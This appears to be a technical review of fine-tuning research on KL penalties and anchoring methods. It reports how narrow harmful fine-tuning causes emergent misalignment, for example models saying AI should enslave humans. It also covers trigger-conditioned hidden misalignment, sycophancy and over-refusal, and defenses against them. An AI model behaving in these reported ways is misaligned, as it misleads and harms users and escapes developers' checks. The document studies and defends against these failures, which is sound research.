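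Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Four-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks 5.7 percentage points more often than its original did, so training it to match the original should reduce over-refusal. Repairs that only reward refusing don't correct for this. Tan and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured harmful compliance and general chat quality. Neither set of tests would reveal a moderate rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

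Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that freezes the weights most important to reasoning during this training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safe answers, and justifies this with KL divergence. Among all distributions that contain only safe answers, the one with the smallest divergence to the model is the model's own distribution with the unsafe answers removed. If the model answers safely with probability s, this divergence is −ln s, which is 0.92 nats when s is 0.4 and 0.11 nats when s is 0.9. Safe answers from another model have a larger divergence unless their distribution is the same.

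This supports choosing training answers close to the model's own, though *ThinkSafe* cautions that the divergence alone doesn't determine later performance. It doesn't test adding a KL penalty to refusal training, and neither does the comparison in *Safety Tax*, which varied the safety data instead. A direct test would train the same model on the same refusals with and without the penalty, then measure reasoning, harmful compliance and over-refusal.

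The penalty would probably work best on reasoning problems and harmless requests, where the model from before safety training is a good teacher. That model often complies with harmful requests, so applying the penalty to them would counteract the new refusals.

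## A KL penalty against harmful generalization from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a well-behaved model harmful on unrelated questions. The original model doesn't have this fault, so it is a good teacher on most prompts. But fine-tuning is meant to teach the model something new, and a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original may prevent that too.

### Emergent misalignment

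Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on held-out requests. It also began to praise Nazi ideology, give illegal advice and assert that AI should enslave humans in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

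The intent implied by the training data seems to matter. Training on secure code didn't have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned.

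Insecure code doesn't have this effect on every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the eight questions behind the 20 percent figure were selected after the fact, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave about 6 percent. Subtly harmful advice affects small models more strongly than insecure code does, which makes it useful for experiments with little compute.

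### Anchoring a model on its own fine-tuning data

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models may not recognise a harmful dataset by looking at it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tests protections that such a company could build into every training run. One of them adds a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, with the fine-tuning data as the calibration set. The penalty therefore makes the new task harder to learn, because it applies to the same tokens the student is being trained on. It doesn't compare the two models on everyday questions, so any protection there depends on how the student generalises from the training data.

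Kaczér and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices, so the teacher took up almost no extra memory. They used four harmful datasets of 6,000 examples and trained on 90 percent of each. The code dataset is the insecure code from Betley and colleagues. The legal, medical and security datasets contain innocent questions with subtly dangerous answers, written by Anthropic's Claude. The students were Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

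After training, each model answered eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50. An answer with a coherence score below 50 counted as incoherent.

They also asked each model 30 held-out questions from its training domain to measure how much of the harmful task it had learned. They wanted this score to stay high because the harmful task stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach, and a method that blocks it may block harmless tasks as well.

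### What the penalty prevents

The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.1. Each cell gives the percentage of answers, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Dataset | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 → 0.38 | 18.99 → 0.62 | 51.60 → 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 → 2.21 | 22.67 → 2.25 | 22.73 → 8.73 |
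| Medical | 19.75 → 1.58 | 11.21 → 0.54 | 51.73 → 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 → 2.04 | 19.38 → 1.79 | 16.83 → 6.57 |

General misalignment fell by more than 90 percent on every dataset. The answers also became far more coherent, which strengthens the result because incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so a model can get a low misalignment rate by producing nonsense. Before any fine-tuning, 0.08 percent of the model's answers were misaligned and 1.08 percent were incoherent.

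The larger model was more susceptible, and the penalty protected it nearly as well. With the penalty, its general misalignment fell from 40.83 to 5.83 percent on the legal dataset, from 35.42 to 2.50 percent on the medical one, from 40.83 to 2.92 percent on the security one, and from 4.18 percent to zero on code.

The penalty's drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that the models also learned less from the fine-tuning data. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model learned about 69 percent of the harmful behaviour it would otherwise have learned from the medical data, half from the code data, and less than 40 percent from the legal and security data. The 32-billion-parameter model learned only about a quarter from the legal and security data.

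How well λ can separate the narrow task from its broad side effects depends on the dataset. Kaczér and colleagues tried five values on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| λ | Code, general | Code, trained domain | Legal, general | Legal, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 |
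| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

On code, λ = 0.03 removed 87 percent of the general misalignment and left the insecure coding almost intact. On the legal data, no value of λ separated the two, and the general misalignment disappeared together with the bad legal advice. Bad legal advice is probably closer to bad advice in general than insecure code is, which would make it harder for a model to learn one without the other. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found misalignment harder to separate from the task when they trained models on medical advice.

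### Tasks the original model gets wrong

A better test of what a customer would lose is a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues built one, called OpSwap, that requires a model to contradict its earlier training. It consists of arithmetic in which the symbols have changed meaning. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so

(4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2

equals 8 instead of 10, because 4 + 2 is now 8, the division still gives 2, and 8 × 2 is now 10.

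On three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0, 1 and 0 percent, the same as without any training. But with ordinary symbols, accuracy was higher with the penalty (48.2 percent) than after ordinary fine-tuning (37.0 percent).

The loss function alone would not predict such a complete failure. By the weighted average from the first section, a student trained with forward KL and λ = 0.1 should give the correct token a probability of about 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91, even if the teacher gives it almost none. With reverse KL, the optimal probability is about 0.7 when the teacher's is one in a million. Neither would reduce accuracy to zero. Perhaps one pass through the data was too short for the student to get near the optimum. The code may also sum the divergence over tokens but average the cross-entropy, which would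 make the effective weight much larger than 0.1. Repeating the test with smaller values of λ would show whether OpSwap is incompatible with the penalty itself or only with this setting.

The penalty did better on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in training data. Qwen2.5-7B scored zero before training, 41.60 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.55 percent with the penalty. The gain comes from one run, but it looks real because ordinary fine-tuning varied little, averaging 40.68 percent over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.71.

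The penalty interferes most with learning where the teacher is both confident and wrong. In OpSwap, the teacher confidently predicts a different number at almost every step. In the Faroese task, the answer is a phrase from the passage, and the teacher may already give such phrases a fair probability. Novelty doesn't explain the difference, because both tasks were new to the model.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a penalty and to 87.7 percent with a KL weight of 0.1. These are averages over three runs on 100 problems, and the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the three-point difference may be noise. Heavier penalties clearly lowered the final accuracy, to 78.3 percent at a weight of 0.3 and 61.3 percent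 at 1.0, which is lower than before training.

### Why the penalty also blocks useful changes

This is the conflict derived in the first section, except that here the KL penalty works against learning from the fine-tuning data, whatever it contains. If the student raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the penalty is the same whether that token begins dangerous medical advice or the right answer to a sum.

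Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found the same when fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics and programming data. They measured aspects of alignment such as refusal, truthfulness, bias and willingness to accept shutdown. Across four models, fine-tuning improved 28 of 60 measurements and worsened 30. They then added a KL penalty when fine-tuning two of the models. As its weight rose from 0 to 0.5, the average change from the original model fell from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points, and the number of clearly shifted measurements fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. The penalty reduced both improvements and deteriorations.

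Another example comes from subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a series of KL weights for a Qwen model at risk of learning to give malicious responses:

| Method | Misaligned responses (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.3 | 99.2 |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.1 | 96.4 |
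| KL, λ = 2 | 9.9 | 91.1 |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.6 | 87.6 |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5 | 99.9 |

Corridor regularization penalizes the model only when it drifts too far along an internal direction associated with the trait. It removed most of the misalignment without the loss of accuracy. Misalignment rates vary by several points between runs, but the 12-point difference in accuracy at the heaviest KL weight is hard to attribute to chance. Constraining only what is relevant to the unwanted trait therefore looks promising, provided that researchers can identify it.

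### Other protections

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with several alternatives. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the OpSwap column is an average over the three versions with swapped symbols.

| Method | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Harmful, trained domain | OpSwap | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
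| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature-space distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

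The feature-space method, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the student's and the original model's activations at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect at any penalty weight from 0.01 to 1. It didn't slow the learning of the harmful task either, so the penalty weights may have been too small, and the result is weak evidence against anchoring activations in general.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait. To find one for "evil", Kaczér and colleagues recorded the model's average activations under a system prompt to be evil and under one to be helpful, then subtracted the second from the first. They added this vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model in the evil direction, this is meant to reduce how far training shifts the weights that way. The method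 prevented general misalignment best on average, but it also blocked most of the harmful legal and security advice in the trained domains. In reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce its own correct answers while the vector is active, GSM8K accuracy fell from 90.7 percent without the vector to 66.0 percent with a weak one and 38.3 percent with a strong one.

Inoculation prompting has the same purpose but uses a system prompt during training, "You are an evil, malicious assistant". The harmful answers then fit the instructions, so the model needn't become harmful by default. This was only modestly effective on the smaller model. On the larger one, it cut general misalignment on the legal data from 40.83 to 4.50 percent, but it also halved the harmful behaviour in the trained domain.

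Interleaving mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the fine-tuning data. Adding 5 percent of randomly chosen examples prevented most of the misalignment without slowing the new task, though about as many answers were incoherent as after ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues improved on this by choosing the examples. They scored each one by comparing its average loss per token under the original model with its loss under models they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets:

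score = (misaligned models' loss − original model's loss) ÷ (original model's loss + a small constant)

If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned models, its score is about 0.5. The misaligned models assign high-scoring answers a lower probability than the original does, so training on these answers should counteract misalignment most strongly. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the students less coherent, so the researchers filtered out answers with words such as "sorry" near the beginning.

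Kaczér and colleagues judge selected interleaving the best method because it prevented about 94 percent of the general misalignment and didn't block any of the tasks they tested. That judgment depends on how much incoherent answers matter. Misaligned and incoherent answers together make up 14.4 percent of general answers with selected interleaving and 2.9 percent with the KL penalty. A company whose customers mainly adjust tone or format might prefer the KL penalty, but one whose customers teach the model unusual tasks would have good reason to avoid it.

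The advantage of selecting examples is also less clear on the larger model. With 5 percent of added data, selected interleaving produced less general misalignment than random interleaving on the code and medical datasets, but slightly more on legal and security. Averaged over the four datasets, 4.5 percent of answers were misaligned with selected interleaving and 2.8 percent with the KL penalty. Increasing the added data to 50 percent reduced misalignment with selected interleaving to 0.3 percent, but required more training compute.

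One variant uses harmless prompts with answers written by the original model, as in Thinking Machines' attempt to preserve Qwen3-8B's chat abilities. With 5 percent of such data, the 32-billion-parameter model had about the same general misalignment as with random interleaving, but 1.8 percent of its answers were incoherent, compared with 7.4 percent for random interleaving. It also kept nearly all of the trained behaviour. Text from the original model may therefore provide some of the benefit of a KL penalty without directly opposing the new task.

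Stopping training early is simpler than any of these methods. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code and looked for the last one with no statistically significant misalignment. On average, the copies they selected had learned 93 percent of the task. But a lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that the misalignment was zero. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would be enough, because their 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun to appear.

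### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Interleaving and inoculation prompting may partly hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Another model, fine-tuned on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes, answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

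After inoculation prompting, the original training prompt could bring the misalignment back, and so could harmless prompts of a similar form. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, which might prevent this better because it restrains the student on the kind of prompt that acts as a trigger. But harmful behaviour remained in the trained domains at λ = 0.1, which suggests that some triggers would still work.

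Researchers had disagreed about whether interleaving prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 and traced much of the disagreement to the short standard evaluation questions. Making the questions longer substantially changed the measured misalignment. No single property of the interleaved data explained the conflicting results, but its position in a certain region of the model's activations predicted whether it would work. Rewriting harmless examples to fall within this region reduced misalignment in both models.

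This makes the exact rates reported by Kaczér and colleagues less certain, since they used the standard questions. Most of their results also come from single runs. The legal dataset with λ = 0.1 appears twice in their paper, with general misalignment of 2.21 percent in one place and 2.96 in the other, so differences between methods of less than a percentage point mean little. When they repeated some of the scoring with GPT-4o as the judge, the scores changed but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The fall from about 25 percent to 2 or 3 is far too large for this kind of variation to explain. Their evidence on useful tasks is more limited, covering only one invented arithmetic task, one language and one small reinforcement learning experiment.

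A single misalignment rate also may not show which kinds of harm remain. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 items that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found models with nearly the same overall rate but very different patterns of misbehaviour. A KL penalty that leaves 2 percent of answers misaligned could therefore have reduced most kinds of harm evenly, or removed some and left others untouched.

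### Blocking selected features

BLOCK-EM (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) keeps the frozen original model as a reference but penalises only changes in a few internal features linked to misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu developed the method mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They fine-tuned a copy on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then compared it with the original using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features.

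They looked for features that had changed and that could also control the behaviour. Pushing such a feature one way had to make the original model misaligned, and pushing it the other way had to make the misaligned copy behave better. They kept 20 features from the 20th of the model's 32 layers. During later fine-tuning, each feature that rises with misalignment adds this penalty:

penalty = max(0, student's activation − original's activation)²

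For a feature that rises with misalignment, if the original's activation is 2 and the student's is 3, the penalty is 1. If the student's is 1, there is no penalty, because the change is in the safe direction. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty subtracts the student's activation from the original's instead. It doesn't restrict any other changes to the model.

BLOCK-EM reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of harmful fine-tuning data, using features found only in the financial experiment. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1 percent. Penalising randomly chosen features didn't produce the same benefit. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than a KL penalty at similar levels of task performance. It also beat inoculation prompting and steering.

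These results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued for several more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a heavy penalty. They suspected that the layers after the 20th had learned to work around the constraint, but misalignment still returned when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the 20th layer's activations with the original model's as the student generated each token, so the harmful signal must already have been present at that layer. They searched that layer again and found other features that could control the behaviour. When they repeated the long training run with both the old and the new features blocked, misalignment stayed consistently lower.

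## How far a small calibration set protects a model

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the fine-tuning data, where it opposed the new task at every token. A developer can instead compute the penalty on a separate calibration set of examples where the model's behaviour shouldn't change. Such a set covers only a tiny part of what a model can do, so its value depends on how far the protection extends beyond those examples.

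### A penalty on separate examples

In 2025 a group of alignment researchers studied what they called selective generalization, which means training a model so that its new skills generalise but the unwanted behaviour learned alongside them doesn't. They assumed that a developer has only a few examples of good behaviour, less than a quarter of the amount of training data, and that these don't cover every situation in which bad behaviour might appear. Their loss was

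total loss = cross-entropy on the task data + λ × KL(student ‖ original) on the calibration set

This is reverse KL, and no anchor term applies to the task data.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. As in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the model was meant to learn the bad advice but behave normally on other subjects. The calibration set had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. GPT-4.1-nano scored the model's answers from 0 to 100. The original model's answers never scored below 80, so they counted any answer that did as misaligned. This is much stricter than the cutoff of 30 that Kaczér and colleagues used, so the misalignment rates aren't comparable.

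Their second experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dataset that contained no bad behaviour. In some examples a user asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and the assistant confirmed it. Training on this data improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainder problems, which the data never mentioned. It also made the model more sycophantic, in that it more often confirmed false claims even when it could answer the same question correctly if asked plainly. The effect was larger for mathematics than for capital cities or medical advice. To prevent the sycophancy, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities.

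They compared the KL penalty with several other uses of the same examples, including mixing them into the training data, penalising changes in internal activations, and removing the part of each task update that lay along the gradient on the calibration examples. They concluded that the KL penalty outperformed the more sophisticated methods. Mixing in the examples wasn't enough to prevent misalignment, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it made the model learn less from the task. No method avoided this trade-off completely, though longer training with the KL penalty improved it.

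The medical result is fairly reliable. It varied little between runs, and separate work on the same medical data also found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing. The sycophancy results varied widely between runs, even without any protection, so the ranking of methods for sycophancy is less certain.

### Matching a distribution or imitating an answer

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student still matches it exactly. If the stored answer continues with the third token, the gradient of the cross-entropy on the three logits is 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, so training on cross-entropy pushes the student away from the original. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero. If the student later drifts, the KL penalty responds to changes that cross-entropy does not detect, as in the comparison of QAD with QAT.

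A reader of the study objected that distillation and cross-entropy training should be nearly equivalent if the original model had written the answers. For forward KL, this is true on average, because cross-entropy on the original's own text equals the divergence plus a constant. Some difference would remain with a small fixed set, because the student can memorise the particular answers in it. The study also used reverse KL, which weights errors differently.

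The researchers replied that the answers hadn't come from the model, and that this probably explained the gap. Mixing taught the student the habits of one particular dataset, while the KL penalty on the same text kept it consistent with the original. They also acknowledged that the dataset paired better answers with worse ones, and that some of the better ones were good only by comparison. They agreed that the experiment should be repeated with answers sampled from the original model.

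Until someone does this, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from matching a distribution and how much comes from using the model's own behaviour as the target. Mixing clearly works better with better examples. A more varied safety dataset worked better than the original examples, and Kaczér and colleagues prevented most misalignment by interleaving examples to which their misaligned models assigned low probability.

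### Protection weakens with distance

The subject of the calibration data also mattered. In the sycophancy experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors. The researchers report that protection generally weakens as the calibration data becomes less related in meaning to the test questions, but they didn't measure this distance, and they call the evidence anecdotal.

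To study coverage more closely, they built a toy problem. The model receives the coordinates of a point in a square, along with a trigger word or phrase, and must say whether the point is orange, blue or green. The triggers fall into seven categories of 15 each, including positive emotions. They first trained the Gemma model until it named the colours of new points perfectly. Then they changed the rule for positive emotions only, so that points in the upper half of the square became blue and the rest orange.

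The model learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero, probably because it applied the new rule to them too. Adding examples coloured by the old rule, with one trigger from another category, restored the right answers for that trigger but did little for anything else. Adding five triggers from one category, with 20 points each, raised accuracy throughout that category. Accuracy also rose in categories the added examples didn't include, an effect the researchers call spillover.

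A model can easily memorise a single trigger as an exception. With several triggers, it may more easily learn that the new rule applies only to positive emotions. If so, varied examples should protect more than many examples of the same thing. However, the researchers mixed these examples into ordinary training and used no KL penalty, so the toy model is better for explaining why mixing fails than for predicting how far a KL penalty's protection would extend.

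### Choosing text where the student differs most

When a repair starts from a damaged model, a developer can choose calibration text on which the student already differs most from its teacher. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *FidelityQ* for models with two-bit weights. They compute the forward KL divergence at every token position, using only the teacher's 512 most likely tokens. They score each passage by averaging the divergence over the quarter of its positions where it is highest, and keep the highest-scoring passages.

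The score differs from a plain average when the damage is concentrated in a few positions. Suppose one passage of eight tokens has a divergence of 0.1 nats at every position, while another has 0.3 nats at two positions and none elsewhere. The first passage has the higher plain average (0.1 against 0.075 nats), but the second has the higher average over the worst quarter of positions (0.3 against 0.1 nats).

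Real damage is concentrated on a small share of tokens. In a Llama-2-7B model with two-bit weights and four-bit activations, the worst tenth of tokens accounted for 45 percent of the total divergence, so their average divergence was about seven times that of the rest. Chen and colleagues also found that the remaining errors were concentrated on tokens the teacher predicted confidently. The average divergence can therefore look small even when the student gets some of the teacher's most confident predictions badly wrong.

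Training on the chosen text adjusts only two magnitudes for each row of a weight matrix. Every weight in the row takes one of four values, the positive or negative of either magnitude. Llama-2-7B has about 2.7 million of these magnitudes for roughly 6.5 billion weights. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, so the method relies on the text as well as on the teacher.

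One Qwen3-8B-Base student was trained on the selected passages and another on a random set of the same size. On the 1 percent of held-out tokens where the untrained student had diverged most from the teacher, perplexity was 79.8 with the selected passages and 96.7 with the random ones. A gain of this size on 1 percent of tokens lowers the average loss by about 0.002 nats, so a test of average quality would almost certainly miss it. Over all the held-out tokens, the two students differed by only 0.08 percent.

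In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, selection had a modest effect on average perplexity (lower is better), and using a larger calibration set had a greater effect. C4 and FineWeb are collections of web text.

| Calibration text | Passages | WikiText2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 512 | 17.05 | 24.46 |
| Highest scores | 512 | 16.69 | 24.37 |
| C4 only | 512 | 17.18 | 24.43 |
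| C4 only | 1,024 | 16.44 | 23.34 |
| C4 and FineWeb | 512 | 16.83 | 24.33 |
| C4 and FineWeb | 1,024 | 16.26 | 23.44 |

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of a larger set. Training makes three passes over the text, one passage at a time, so doubling the set also doubles the number of updates. The comparison also uses only one random selection. Still, selection seems most useful when a developer cares about rare, severe errors or can't do more training. It requires one run of each model over the candidate passages. The ranking can be reused across activation precisions, since the passages chosen for different precisions overlapped by 80 to 90 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random choices.

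This method works only if the student is already damaged. Before fine-tuning begins, the student is identical to the original model, so every passage scores zero. A developer would have to recompute the scores during training or predict where the damage will appear.

### Adapters trained on a thousand captions

A small calibration set can also do harm if the student fits it too closely. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested 16 quantization methods on ten models of the CLIP type, which classify an image by finding the caption that fits it best. Methods that needed data used 1,000 captioned images from a public collection. The researchers tested the quantized models on other datasets, such as ImageNet, and counted a model as failed if its accuracy dropped by more than 5 percent relative to the original's.

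Simple rounding failed in 62.0 percent of cases. A method that trained low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights, failed in 42.4 percent. Rotating the weights and activations before rounding spreads out extreme values and reduced failures to 5.6 percent without training. Combining rotation with trained rounding step sizes produced no failures.

Bouguerra and colleagues argue that rounding error affects a weight matrix in every direction, while a low-rank adapter can correct only a few, so the adapter can't repair the damage and instead overfits the 1,000 examples. They don't report a test that would separate these two problems, such as comparing the adapters' accuracy on new images from the same collection with their accuracy on ImageNet. But training all the weights failed less often than training adapters, even though it gives a model far more parameters to overfit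 with. This suggests that the adapters' inability to correct the error may matter more than overfitting.

The source of the images had little effect on accuracy, which fell by about 6.5 percent with each of the three collections. It had more effect on how well calibrated the models were. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. The most carefully curated collection preserved this property significantly better than the noisier ones. A calibration set can therefore seem adequate when judged by accuracy but still preserve other properties poorly.

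### Anchors made of random tokens

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CFA* that a calibration set of random tokens can work better than one of real examples, which suggests that protection doesn't depend entirely on meaning. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, by reinforcement learning on one of three tasks (finding a path through a grid, answering medical questions about images, or solving visual puzzles), then looked for losses on ten other benchmarks.

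Many of these losses did not show up in the averages. One 2-billion-parameter model trained on navigation gained 0.4 percent on average across the ten benchmarks but lost 40.5 percent of its score at counting objects. Kumar and colleagues therefore focus on the benchmark with the largest drop in each run.

Their method, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), works as follows:

1. They generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, drawing each token at random from the whole vocabulary with equal probability.
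2. The frozen original model processes these sequences once. At each position, they average the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by the original's probabilities, and store the result. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token.
3. During training, the student processes a batch of the same sequences at every step, and the loss includes the penalty

penalty = λ × average over positions of [w × ‖student's average embedding − original's average embedding‖²]

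The weight w is the variance of the original model's log-probabilities. It is largest where a few tokens are plausible, and close to zero where the model gives nearly all the probability to one token or spreads it evenly over all of them.

Unlike KL, this penalty tolerates substitutions between similar tokens. Suppose "big", "large" and "carrot" have embeddings of 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Moving 0.3 of the probability from "big" to either "large" or "carrot" gives a forward KL divergence of 0.233 nats. The squared distance between average embeddings is 0.0009 for the move to "large" and 1.44 for the move to "carrot".

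The table shows the largest relative loss, in percent, on any of the ten benchmarks. "Ordinary KL" is the usual penalty for diverging from the original model, computed on the responses the student writes for the training task. "Real anchors" uses the same penalty as CFA but computes it on images and questions from five areas of ability.

| Model size | Training task | Ordinary KL | Real anchors | CFA |
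|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Navigation | 33.2 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| 2B | Medical | 36.0 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| 2B | Puzzles | 28.4 | 20.2 | 9.1 |
| 4B | Navigation | 6.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4B | Medical | 16.8 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| 4B | Puzzles | 7.8 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 8B | Navigation | 14.2 | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| 8B | Medical | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 8B | Puzzles | 9.6 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

The models trained with CFA learned the new tasks about as well as the others. Each training step took 11 percent longer with CFA and 37 percent longer with ordinary KL, which requires running the original model on new responses at every step. When scores were averaged over three runs of the 2-billion-parameter model on navigation, the largest loss was 3.8 percent with CFA and 33.2 percent with ordinary KL.

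The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL, though, because CFA uses different text, a different distance, position weights and a slightly different reinforcement learning algorithm. Kumar and colleagues also chose the settings for each method that scored best on the new task, which probably favoured a light KL penalty.

A smaller experiment on the 2-billion-parameter navigation model separates the effects of most of these changes. It uses the same algorithm throughout, and that algorithm had a worst loss of about 28 percent without any anchor.

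| Penalty | Real anchors | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL, all positions equal | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| KL, weighted positions | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| Embedding distance, all positions equal | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| Embedding distance, weighted positions | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Plain KL on random tokens removed about half the loss, and weighting the positions removed most of the rest. Choosing between KL and embedding distance seems less important. With weighted positions, the two differ by 2.3 points, well within the uncertainty of a single benchmark score, and the KL version learned the navigation task better, at 91.9 percent against 87.0. Random sequences probably contain many positions where the original model gives no next token a clearly higher probability than the others, which would explain why weighting the positions matters so much more on random sequences.

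### Why random text can work

Xin and colleagues found that distilling a rounded model on random tokens recovered almost none of its lost accuracy. Their student was already damaged and had to regain particular abilities. In CFA, the student starts as an exact copy of the original, so the anchor only has to detect changes. Random text can reveal a change in the weights even if it doesn't resemble any useful task.

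Kumar and colleagues make this precise with a transfer coefficient. A weight change alters the outputs on both an ability and the anchors, and the coefficient is the largest ratio of the first effect to the second over all the directions in which training moves the weights. For small changes, the divergence on the ability can't exceed the coefficient times the divergence on the anchors.

Suppose training can change the weights in only two directions, by amounts a and b. The divergence is 4a² on a set of real anchors and a² + b² on a set of random ones. For an ability whose divergence is also 4a², the coefficient is 1 with the real anchors and 4 with the random ones, so the real anchors protect it better. For an ability whose divergence is 4b², the coefficient is still 4 with the random anchors but infinite with the real ones, because they don't restrict b. Real examples give good protection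 to the abilities they cover but may leave others unprotected.

Tests on six more benchmarks fit this account. The worst loss was 7.4 percent with CFA and 29.9 percent with real anchors. The real anchors preserved text recognition but not diagram understanding, and their examples covered only the first of these.

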